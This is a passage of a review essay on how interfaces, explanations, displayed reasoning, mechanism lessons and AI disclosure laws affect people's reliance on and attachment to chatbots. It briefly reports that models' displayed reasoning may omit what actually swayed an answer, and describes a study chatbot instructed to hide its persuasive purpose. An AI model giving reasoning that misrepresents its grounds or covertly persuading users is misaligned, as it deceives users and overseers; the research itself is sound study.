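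A user who wants to catch a systematic error needs evidence from outside the model, such as a reference work. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared this kind of evidence with chatbots' explanations of their answers. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each and showed them answers, half of them wrong, from an imaginary chatbot named Theta. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to websites, some with both and some with neither. The table gives the share of people who agreed with Theta.

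| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong, so when answers came without explanations or links, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones. Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Links raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, as appropriate reliance requires.

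But 189 of the 308 people never clicked a link. When people clicked a link beside a wrong answer, they answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues caution that poor links could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

In the same experiment, three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues had generated for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One explanation from Theta put more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but then gave Brazil's population as around 213 million and the continent's as around 430 million, which makes Brazil's share slightly less than half.

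People agreed with wrong answers about 73% of the time when given no explanation, 83.3% when given a consistent explanation, and 69.7% when given one that contradicted itself. Contradictions thus seem to have cancelled the explanations' added persuasiveness, but people still accepted most of the wrong answers.

Participants had to notice these contradictions on their own. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight them, which might help the many people who missed or ignored them, but they didn't test this. The contradictions also arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in ways that made people doubt the answers anyway. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the experiment can't show whether highlighting contradictions would also lead people to reject right answers.

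Showing users contradictions within a reply might lead to better decisions than showing them conflicts between replies. Lee and colleagues' passages supported two countries equally well, so readers had to guess, whereas the reply about Brazil contained the figures needed to correct it. However, nine of the 12 wrong explanations were internally consistent, so a tool that marks contradictions would have marked nothing in them.

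### Shading improbable words

An interface can highlight the least probable words in a single reply without generating alternative replies. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this with 30 programmers in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*. Each programmer had ten minutes to repair each of three short programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. One program had no highlighting, another had highlights on the tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and the third had highlights on the tokens that other programmers had tended to change when repairing the same code.

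Programmers took 9.3 minutes on average without highlighting, 9.6 minutes with improbable tokens highlighted, and 8.6 minutes with highlights based on other programmers' repairs. The repair-based highlights were significantly faster than the probability highlights, but their advantage over plain code could have been chance. The programs passed 38%, 30% and 50% of automatic tests respectively, but these differences were not statistically significant. The repair-based highlights were also close to an answer key, because they came from people who had already repaired the same programs, and no such record exists for new code.

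Probability highlighting failed largely because an improbable word is often a good one. Dozens of names might suit a new function, so whichever one the model produces will have a low probability. In one of the paper's examples, the highlighting drew attention to a function's name, when the mistake was a 1 that should have been −1. Programmers left 74% of the improbable tokens unchanged when they were highlighted and 77% of the same tokens when they weren't.

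Vasconcelos and colleagues also showed the programmers a design that listed alternatives when the user hovered over a highlighted token. Participants saw little use for it, because replacing a single token was easier than reading a list. They would have preferred alternatives for a whole line or block of code. Almost all disliked exact percentages, which took effort to interpret and didn't tell them what to fix.

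Some participants also read meaning into unhighlighted code. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted". That assumption is dangerous even when the highlights are good, because software can't highlight missing code, and one of the programs failed to handle a special case. *SpanUQ* raises the same concern about ordinary text, where users may think the system has checked every sentence it left unmarked.

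A newer experiment suggests that word shading can even increase reliance. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw plain answers, and another quarter saw a heatmap in which a darker red background meant a less probable word. The rest saw either one uncertainty score for the whole answer or a diagram with a score for each step of the argument. Everyone could follow links and search the web.

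People agreed with the chatbot 67.4% of the time when they saw plain answers and 73.0% of the time when they saw the heatmap. Agreement rose about as much for wrong answers (from roughly 52% to 57%) as for right ones (from 83% to 89%). Accuracy stayed at around 65%. Perhaps a few red words made the rest of the page look safe, as they did for some of the programmers, though the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

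The diagram had a different side effect. It didn't change how often people agreed with the chatbot, but it partly replaced their own checking, even though it was meant to show where the chatbot might be wrong. People who saw the diagram clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for people who saw plain answers, and they searched the web less often. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information.

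None of the three displays significantly changed how often people answered correctly, though people became less confident in their own answers with the single score. The displays are hard to compare directly because the heatmap used word probabilities, while the other two used the model's own estimates of its uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues note that models often give overconfident estimates, so the scores themselves, rather than how they were displayed, may explain some of the failure.

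### Is variation a sign of a machine?

Swoopes and colleagues hoped that seeing answers vary would also make users anthropomorphize the system less. This requires users to associate variation with machines, but people's answers vary too. One participant pointed out that a person who answers the same question ten times will keep the main point and change the rest. Another rated the system "very lifelike" because of "all these different responses". In Lee and colleagues' experiment, some people said the passages conflicted because the AI could get confused.

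These are only a few remarks, so they don't show how common such reactions are. But they fit Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory, which implies that puzzling replies could make a chatbot seem more human.

A model's answers vary for different reasons than a person's. Someone who names Keira on Monday and Clarissa on Tuesday has changed her mind or forgotten what she said. GPT-4 started from the same question each time, and none of its ten replies influenced the others. This isn't obvious from seeing the replies together on a page.

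*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a demonstration using the game of twenty questions. The user asks the chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. The answers might establish that the object is wooden, smaller than a car and common in homes. If the user gives up and asks what it was, the chatbot might say it was a chair. If the user then regenerates that reply, the chatbot might say it was a table.

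Both objects fit every earlier answer. But a person who had chosen a chair at the start would have to name the chair every time. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the model never settled on an object. It produced each answer, including the object it named when the user asked, to fit the ones before. They compare a chatbot to an improvising performer who makes up a character along the way, rather than an actor who has studied the part.

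If the object changes, the demonstration shows that the model hadn't committed to the first one. But the object may stay the same even if the model hadn't chosen it in advance, because the earlier answers may leave only one plausible object, or the model may give one object a much higher probability than the rest.

Shanahan and colleagues noted that a chatbot playing twenty questions could commit to an object by recording it in a monologue hidden from the user. Newer models that reason before they reply could choose a chair this way at the start of the game. Whether they can still see that choice ten questions later depends on whether the application keeps the reasoning in the model's context.

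*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard chat interfaces discard the model's reasoning after each turn, so a secret word the model chooses in its first turn is gone by the next. The paper documents the resulting failures in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini with Gemini 3 and Claude with Sonnet 4.5.

They also proved that no model can avoid the problem if its only input is the visible conversation. Suppose a game of hangman has reached "CA_" and the user guesses T. The right answer is yes if the secret word is "cat" and no if it is "car". But the visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the model is equally likely to answer yes in both and can't be reliably right.

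To test this, Baldelli and colleagues stopped games partway and copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model for its secret word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the conversation so far. A model with a fixed secret should confirm the word it revealed and reject all the others. Models that saw only the visible conversation failed regardless of their size. Adding existing memory systems, which store and retrieve facts from a conversation, didn't solve the problem. Keeping all the hidden reasoning from turn to turn is enough in principle, but the reasoning is long and adds computation to every later turn. Baldelli and colleagues instead gave models a short private notepad, which made their answers consistent.

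So the twenty-questions demonstration can still work on models that reason before they reply, as long as the application discards the reasoning. It would fail in a product that keeps the reasoning or a private note, because the chatbot would name the same object every time, as a person would. Designers who use the game to show people that they are talking to a machine would have to retest it whenever the product's memory changes. Neither paper tested how users react when the chatbot's answer changes from a chair to a table. Some may realise that nobody was thinking of a chair, but others may decide that the chatbot cheated, as a person might.

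## Explaining how the model works

A user who sees the chair change to a table may need someone to explain that the model had never picked an object. This would be a mechanism explanation, which describes how the model produces text.

When a chatbot explains an answer, it usually gives reasons to believe the answer (a justification) rather than describing how the model produced it. For example, if a user asks whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach, a chatbot may say 7 and describe the muscle contractions that push the food down. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, justifications made people agree more with both right and wrong answers.

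Explaining the mechanism would mean telling the user that the model gave each possible next token a probability and that the software picked "7". The same explanation applies to a wrong answer, so she can't use it to work out which answers to doubt. It might still change her idea of what she is talking to, which is what premise 3 requires.

Many chatbots also display reasoning, which is text that the model produces before its answer. This text reads like a justification, although it looks like a view of the mechanism. In the example, it might discuss the length of the oesophagus but would probably never mention tokens or probabilities.

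### Displayed reasoning

Displayed reasoning shows users part of how the model works, because the model produces this text on the way to its answer and an interface can hide or show it. But the text isn't a reliable record of the computation. The model's layers compute every token, including those in the reasoning, and they can use information that the reasoning never mentions. For example, a hint in the user's question might sway the answer while the reasoning gives other grounds for it.

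*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites research showing that models do not always follow the reasoning they display, and experiments in which models reached correct answers through reasoning text that made no sense to a reader. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries instead of the original reasoning text, so what users see may reflect the computation even less closely.

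Palod and colleagues tested how showing a model's reasoning affects trust. They gave each of 125 high-school graduates eight problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek's R1 model, and half the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. The table shows how many answers they accepted.

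| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the model's full reasoning accepted many more right answers but no more wrong ones. This only partly supports their conclusion that reasoning text makes people accept more answers whether they are right or wrong. With 25 people in each group, though, the true effect on wrong answers could easily be an increase or decrease of ten points.

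The full text may have helped because muddled reasoning alerted people to some wrong answers. People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the text helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. They also judged answers more accurately when they found the text unhelpful, because most of those answers were wrong.

Participants also judged whether each text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the full reasoning texts and 83.0% of the justifications. They found the justifications helpful more often even though a different model had written them after R1 answered, so the justifications played no part in producing the answer.

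Readers are also poor at noticing what reasoning leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgment about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable, along with the reasoning for it. Even when asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error, people noticed only 39% of the missing steps, compared with 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details. When the reasoning had no error, 16% still reported one. People's trust in the system was closely tied to whether they agreed with its verdict.

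The experiment can't show whether displaying reasoning raises trust, because everyone in it saw some reasoning. It does show how hard it is to spot gaps in reasoning, even when they weaken the argument. If the reasoning leaves out a hint that swayed the model, the argument may have no gap for a reader to notice.

Displayed reasoning can also make a chatbot seem more human. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Some saw a panel that showed the chatbot "thinking" for five seconds before it gave its advice. One version of this text was about empathy and support, and another was about evidence and expertise. The advice came from the same prompt in every group.

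People who saw the supportive text rated the chatbot's empathy at 55.6 out of 100, compared with 45.8 among people who saw no thinking. They also rated its warmth higher, at 4.7 compared with 4.0 on a seven-point scale. The expert text raised ratings of understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6. One participant said the pause to think "made the conversation feel more real and human", though others found the sympathy fake or the wait annoying.

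Cox and colleagues had instructed GPT-4o to write this "thinking" as statements of the chatbot's values and intentions, like those that commercial chatbots increasingly display. Because it was not reasoning in the usual sense, the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if users saw a model's unedited reasoning. It does show that a panel that seems to reveal how a chatbot works can make the chatbot seem more like a caring person.

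### Machine, tool or companion

A plain account of next-token prediction should be less likely to have that effect. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues tested one in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024, they recruited 470 American adults who knew little about AI. About a quarter watched no video, and the rest watched one of three, each under five minutes.

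The machine video explained next-word prediction with the example "My favorite summer activity is going to the...", which a model might continue with "beach", "waterpark" or "mountains". The tool video listed uses for language models and gave advice on writing prompts. The companion video likened talking to a language model to talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". All three had the same narrator, much the same introduction, and a similar passage about how models learn from text.

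Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. A statistical analysis sorted these capacities into three categories. The "emotional" category also included having intentions, free will and self-awareness.

| Capacities | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
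| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video made people attribute more of a mind to language models. The difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard.

The machine video did not have the opposite effect. People who watched no video gave an average rating of 2.44, and the published averages imply about 2.39 for viewers of the machine and tool videos combined. This counts against premise 3, because the machine video resembles the explanation a designer might put in a chat window.

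The emotional ratings had little room to fall because they were already near the bottom of the scale. The cognitive ratings were above the midpoint, so they had room to fall, and the video's wording may partly explain why they didn't. To explain attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier words, the narrator suggested that viewers had "paid attention" to clues in the beach sentence and said that attention in language models "works similarly". Paying attention was one of the 40 capacities in the survey. The video also never said that a model lacks feelings or understanding, so a viewer could accept everything in it and still think that predicting words well requires a mind.

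The machine video improved people's overall feelings towards language models, which viewers rated at 4.98 out of 7, compared with 4.48 among people who watched no video. Viewers were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). Cox and colleagues describe a similar result from Xu and colleagues, who found that people judged a social chatbot more favourably after an introduction presenting it as either an intelligent entity or a machine than after no introduction. People may like a system better once someone has explained it to them. These results concern general attitudes rather than attachment, but they give no reason to expect that learning how a chatbot works will make people feel less warmly towards it.

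The tool video produced the most trust in what language models write, with an average of 4.77. The companion video, which did most to suggest a mind, produced the least, at 4.31, and the other two groups fell in between. This fits Colombatto and colleagues' finding that people can believe a chatbot has a mind without relying more on its answers.

### Does knowing the mechanism change reliance?

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to a new group of 604 people, again with a quarter watching none. This time people also answered eight of Kim and colleagues' factual questions with help from Theta, the imaginary chatbot. Each of Theta's answers came with an explanation. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half the explanations contradicted themselves, equally often for right and wrong answers.

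The videos did not significantly change how often people agreed with Theta overall. The rate was 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video, 76.6% after the companion video and 75.8% with no video. But the machine video changed how people responded to contradictions.

| Theta's explanation | Agreement, all participants | Agreement after the machine video |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 85.2% | 87.3% |
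| Contradicted itself | 62.3% | 57.1% |

Contradictions reduced agreement by about 23 percentage points across all participants and by 30 points among people who had watched the machine video. Those viewers seem to have taken contradictions more seriously, perhaps because they no longer assumed that Theta understood a subject just because it explained it fluently. They didn't distrust Theta in general.

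This is an improvement only if answers with contradictions are more likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues' experiment couldn't show whether contradictions also lead people to reject right answers, but this one suggests that they do. Participants' accuracy was about 45% whether or not the explanations were consistent. Each question had only two possible answers, so accuracy could stay the same while agreement fell only if people rejected right and wrong answers about equally. Outside the laboratory, contradictions may be more common in wrong answers, in which case the machine video's viewers would benefit from being cautious.

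Using Theta also changed what some people believed about language models. People who had watched the companion video rated the models' cognitive capacities at 5.83 if they hadn't yet used Theta and 5.41 if they had. The tool video's viewers showed a similar drop, from 5.33 to 4.79. In these two groups, a few minutes with an unreliable chatbot lowered cognitive ratings, which the machine video had failed to do. There was no significant drop across all four groups together, and emotional ratings didn't change.

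Other lessons about the mechanism have had mixed effects on reliance. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Puppart and Aru, in which a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails didn't stop people from following its wrong recommendations, but did make them ignore more of its right ones. After a two-hour workshop tested by Clerc and colleagues, students judged a model's answers more accurately and were better at rewording their questions. The workshop was longer and also trained students to question a model's output, so knowledge of the mechanism may have contributed little to these gains.

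### Trying out a model's machinery

People may also come away from a short video knowing less than they think. Cho, Kim and colleagues found signs of this when they evaluated *Transformer Explainer* (2024), a website that runs OpenAI's small, early language model GPT-2 in the user's browser. Users type a sentence, follow it through the layers, see the probabilities of possible next tokens, and move a slider to change the temperature.

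Ninety people who were interested in generative AI but knew little about it each spent up to 45 minutes with the website, a blog post or a series of videos, then took a seven-question quiz. Users of the website answered 73.3% correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups. One of these users compared what they had learned to "a children's drawing of the solar system in crayon". People who watched the videos felt they understood the material about as well as the website's users did, but scored as low as the blog's readers.

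*Transformer Explainer* shows the parts of a model and its final probabilities. PatchLens, a tool Lincroft and colleagues built in 2026, lets users see how a model forms a particular prediction and then interfere with that process. It uses two techniques from mechanistic interpretability, the study of AI models' internal computations.

The first technique, the logit lens, translates a model's intermediate states into words. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each position in the text. Normally, only the list from the last layer becomes a set of scores for the next token. If $h_L$ is that final list and $W$ is the table of weights that converts it, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the scores are

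$$z = W h_L$$

The logit lens applies the same conversion to the list from an earlier layer, $h_\ell$, as if the model had to answer at that point:

$$z_\ell = W h_\ell$$

Lincroft and colleagues use the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. At layer 20, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third at the word "Tower". At each word, the model can use only the text up to that point, so it has connected the tower with Paris before it reaches "is in the city of".

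But the lens can't show whether the model later uses this information. Activation patching, the second technique, tests this by copying an internal state from one run of the model into another. The user takes a second prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model would normally complete with "Rome". She drags the layer-20 state at "Tower" onto the same layer at the last token of "Colosseum". The model then continues from the copied state and predicts "Paris".

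The swap shows that this state carried enough information to change the answer, but not that the model stores the fact only there or that the same swap would work for other landmarks. Lincroft and colleagues warn that users can easily miss such limits because the result doesn't reveal them.

In one experiment, 61 people with no formal background in AI worked through either PatchLens or *Transformer Explainer* and then answered 13 questions about how language models produce text. PatchLens users averaged 7.44 correct answers and *Transformer Explainer* users 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers for PatchLens users to 0.34 more, so it's unclear which tool taught more. One question used the term "weights", which the PatchLens lessons never used. Excluding that question shrinks the gap from 1.22 answers to 0.91. Nobody took the test beforehand,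 so the experiment didn't measure how much either group learned.

Despite their lower scores, PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 out of 5 compared with 3.30. This difference could be due to chance, but like the video viewers' confidence, it is a reason not to judge an explanation by how well people say they understood it.

The clearest difference was that 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 *Transformer Explainer* users. Many adapted the tool's own examples. In one lesson, the prompt mentions an earlier conversation about the user's favourite colour and leaves the model to fill in the colour. The model can only guess, because it has no record of anything outside the prompt. A participant then tried "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". This test could help someone who thinks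 a companion chatbot remembers her, because it shows how the model responds without the notes that the application supplies.

Users can see a model's machinery and still describe it in human terms. One PatchLens user praised the display of "how the AI thinks about each following word". This doesn't prove that the user believed the model has a mind, since people also say that a calculator is thinking. In an earlier workshop, 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens, and some came away less sure that they could explain how a model produces text, including one who became "more aware of how confused I am". Their lower confidence may simply have been more accurate.

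So far, research on these tools shows only that people without training can explore a model's machinery and learn something about it. Neither tool's evaluation measured whether people attributed less of a mind to chatbots, relied on them less or felt less attached to them.

### Telling children what a robot lacks

Experiments with children and robots come closer to measuring attachment. At MIT, Sherry Turkle and colleagues let children meet a humanoid robot called Cog, then showed them how it worked and let them control it. *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) reports that this did not interfere with the children's feelings of companionship. It also describes a study in which children still said a robot had feelings and free will after watching someone program it.

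Van Straten and colleagues suspected that these demonstrations had addressed the wrong belief. The demonstrations showed children that a robot is built and programmed, but children can accept this and still think it has a mind. The researchers therefore told children directly which psychological capacities a robot lacks. The machine video may have had the same weakness as the demonstrations.

In one experiment, 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9 each spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. It chatted, mimed sports for them to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. After the story, for example, the experimenter told half the children that someone had put it into Nao's computer beforehand, and told the others that fairy tales often feature dragons and wizards. Over the session, the first group learned that Nao lacks intelligence, self-consciousness,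 emotions, an identity of its own and an understanding of other people.

These children saw the robot as less alive, less human and less like themselves, and had less of a sense that someone was with them. They also trusted it less, meaning they saw it as less honest and well-meaning. But they felt as close to it as the other children did.

In a further experiment, Van Straten, Peter and colleagues let some of the 168 children, aged 7 to 10, know that a person was operating the robot Nao. In another, reported in *Transparent robots* (2023), the robot itself told some of the 276 children, aged 8 to 10, that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities.

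| What children learned | Anthropomorphism | Trust | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult said what the robot lacks | Fell | Fell | No change |
| A person was operating the robot | Fell | No change | No change |
| The robot said what it lacks | Fell | Fell | Fell |

In all three experiments, children who got the information anthropomorphized the robot less. This supports premise 3, at least when the explanation directly addresses the belief that the robot has a mind or reveals that a person is controlling it. They felt less close to the robot in only one experiment, so the evidence for premise 4b is weaker.

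Repeatedly hearing from the robot itself that it had no feelings may have affected children more than hearing it from an adult, because it changed how the robot behaved towards them. But the third experiment was also the largest, and the first may have had too few children to detect a small drop in closeness.

*Transparent robots* also reports that children's tendency to anthropomorphize the robot mediated the drop in closeness. The information apparently reduced closeness partly by making the robot seem less human, as premise 4b predicts. But a mediation analysis can't rule out the reverse, that children who felt less close to the robot then saw it as less human.

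In an article from the University of Amsterdam (2021), van Straten found the earlier results encouraging because children who can see a robot as a potential friend while knowing its limits may benefit from the relationship without being deceived. The same results are discouraging for a designer who wants to weaken an attachment. All these children were also still getting to know the robot, while someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year is much more attached.

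## Labels and reminders that the user is talking to a machine

New York requires companion chatbots to tell users that the system can't feel human emotion, which is roughly what the robot told the Dutch children. A notice is much easier to add to a chat window than a page of ten replies or a lesson about tokens. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have also chosen notices, but notices can vary widely in what they tell users and when.

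Suppose a man talks every evening to a companion chatbot that plays a character called Mia. The company behind it could add any of the following:

- An identity label at the top of the window tells him at the start that Mia is an AI system.
- A reminder repeats the label later, for example after three hours of conversation.
- In a break in character, the chatbot stops playing Mia for a moment and says that it is a program.
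- An intent disclosure tells him what the company has instructed the chatbot to achieve with him, such as selling him a subscription.

The man installed the app, so he almost certainly knows that Mia is an AI system. He learns nothing new from a label or a reminder, though either might bring the fact back to mind. A break in character gives him the same information, but from the character he is fond of rather than from the app. He can learn something new from an intent disclosure, because the chat window doesn't show the company's instructions.

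### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), Article 50 requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people, such as chatbots, to ensure that users know they are dealing with AI. It doesn't prescribe an interface, so companies can choose how to tell users.

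California and New York have focused on companion chatbots. California's first law on the subject, SB 243, dates from October 2025. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes customer service bots and video game characters that can only talk about the game. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots, according to *SB 300* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), an analysis of a bill to amend the law.

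Under SB 243, a company must label a companion chatbot as artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

An earlier version of the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also analysed, would have required a notice to every user at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The final law dropped this rule for adults, so the man who talks to Mia would probably get no notice in California.

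In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo explains New York's rule. A companion chatbot there must remind users, at intervals of no more than three hours, that no human is replying and that it "is unable to feel human emotion". California's message only identifies the chatbot as artificial. The experiments with children suggest that this difference could matter, since telling them what a robot lacks made them anthropomorphize it less.

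California has since changed its approach. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law.

The new law deletes SB 243's special rules for minors, including the three-hour reminder. From 1 July 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies that let children use companion chatbots must tell them that they are dealing with AI. They must reinforce this notice "periodically during extended interactions", in language and a format suitable for a child. The law gives no interval, but three hours would make little sense, because the default limit for children will be one hour of companion chatbot use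 at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these limits.

| Rule | Who gets the notice | When | What it must convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, general rule | Users, if a reasonable person would be misled | Not specified | The chatbot is artificial and not human |
| SB 243, reminder for minors | Users the company knows to be minors | At least every three hours | The chatbot is artificial and not human, and the user should take a break |
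| New York's law | Users of companion chatbots | At least every three hours | The user is not talking to a human, and the companion can't feel human emotion |
| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Users under 18 | Periodically in long conversations | The user is dealing with an AI system |

In the first half of 2027, between California's old and new rules, companies may have no duty to remind minors that they are talking to a machine, unless another law requires it. The part of Adam's Law that repeals the old reminder requirement sets no effective date, and most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, according to GovBuddy.

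Some adults may also see the new notices, because a company must either determine its users' ages under California's age-assurance rules or give everyone the protections meant for children.

Adam's Law also covers what the chatbot says, and is meant to keep it from contradicting the notices that it is not human. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop it from telling children that it is sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human. They must also try to prevent it from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming a special understanding of the child, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Under SB 243, a companion chatbot could tell a teenager that it loved her as long as she saw a notice every three hours that it was not human.

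Neither Article 50 nor California's laws require companies to disclose what they have instructed a chatbot to achieve with its users. EU rules on political advertising come closer by requiring advertisers to label political advertisements and name their sponsors, but they don't cover chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose adding a similar disclosure to the AI label and tested whether it would make a difference.

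### A label and an intent disclosure compared

The researchers ran their experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. Each of 1,500 British adults rated their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot, and rated the policy again. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, argued for the policy with facts and evidence. The researchers instructed it not to reveal that it was trying to persuade anyone. Participants knew that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy.

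A third of the participants saw an ordinary chat window. Another third first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot, not a person. They could not continue for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the label above and below the conversation.

For the remaining participants, the card also named the policy the chatbot would argue for, quoted the part of its instructions that set this goal, and revealed that it had instructions to conceal its purpose. The banner in their chat window included the words "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". The chatbot behaved the same way for everyone, because the researchers didn't tell it which version a participant had seen.

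Support for the policy rose by an average of 12.6 points with no label, 13.1 points with the AI label, and 6.3 points with a disclosure of the intent and instructions. The label made practically no difference, while the disclosure cut the chatbot's influence roughly in half.

### How to show that a label makes little difference

An ordinary statistical test can't show that a label has no effect, since a small study can miss a real one. This could have happened in Swoopes and colleagues' experiment with 19 people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which assumes that the label has a sizeable effect and checks whether the data contradict this.

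Before collecting the data, they set the limit at 3.7 points in either direction, or about 0.15 standard deviations. If $\delta$ is the label's true effect on the attitude shift, the data have to contradict both of these hypotheses:

$$\delta \le -3.7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \delta \ge 3.7$$

Their statistical model, which allowed for differences between the 60 policies, estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points. The published confidence interval implies a standard error of about 1.23 points, so the estimate is (0.06 + 3.7) / 1.23 ≈ 3.1 standard errors above the lower limit and (3.7 − 0.06) / 1.23 ≈ 3.0 standard errors below the upper one. Both distances exceed the roughly 1.64 needed at the 5% level, so the test rejects effects of −3.7 points or lower and of 3.7 points or higher.

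The label may still have had some effect. The test's limit of 3.7 points is almost 30% of the shift in the group without a label, so an effect could pass the test and still matter. The confidence interval gives a tighter range, from a reduction of 1.97 points to an increase of 2.08, which suggests that the label removed less than a sixth of the chatbot's influence, if any.

### Why the label failed and the intent disclosure worked

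Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards. But nearly everyone knew they were talking to an AI chatbot even without it, as 98% or 99% of each group said so. Almost 30% of the people who had seen no label mistakenly remembered seeing one.

A label might do more for someone who mistakes a chatbot for a person, though an earlier study cited by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gives some reason for doubt. In that study, conversations persuaded people to a similar degree whether they believed they were talking to an AI or a human. Someone who makes this mistake still has a right to know the truth, whether or not knowing it makes the chatbot less persuasive.

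The intent disclosure made people more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, and they reported looking for flaws in the chatbot's arguments more often. They also rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

The disclosure had several parts, and the experiment can't show which mattered. Learning that a chatbot was told to hide its purpose might make people suspicious even if the purpose is harmless. A company that disclosed an ordinary goal its chatbot wasn't told to hide might see a smaller effect. The researchers also chose policies on which chatbots had been fairly persuasive in earlier research, so the disclosure had more influence to reduce than it would on most subjects.

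This supports the idea that exposure can work without changing how human a chatbot seems. People in every group knew that it was a machine, and only those who learned its purpose became more resistant. However, the experiment doesn't show that those people relied on it more appropriately. The chatbot argued with facts, and opinions about policy can't be marked right or wrong, so some participants may have resisted arguments that should have changed their minds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognise that a government that openly uses a chatbot to inform people might lose some persuasive power and public goodwill.

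### From persuasion to attachment

Of the two results, the one for the label is more likely to apply to companion chatbots. The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to AI, and most people who install a companion app know this too. As a rough measure of feeling, participants also rated how warmly they felt towards the chatbot from 0 to 100, and another equivalence test ruled out an effect of the label larger than 5.2 points in either direction.

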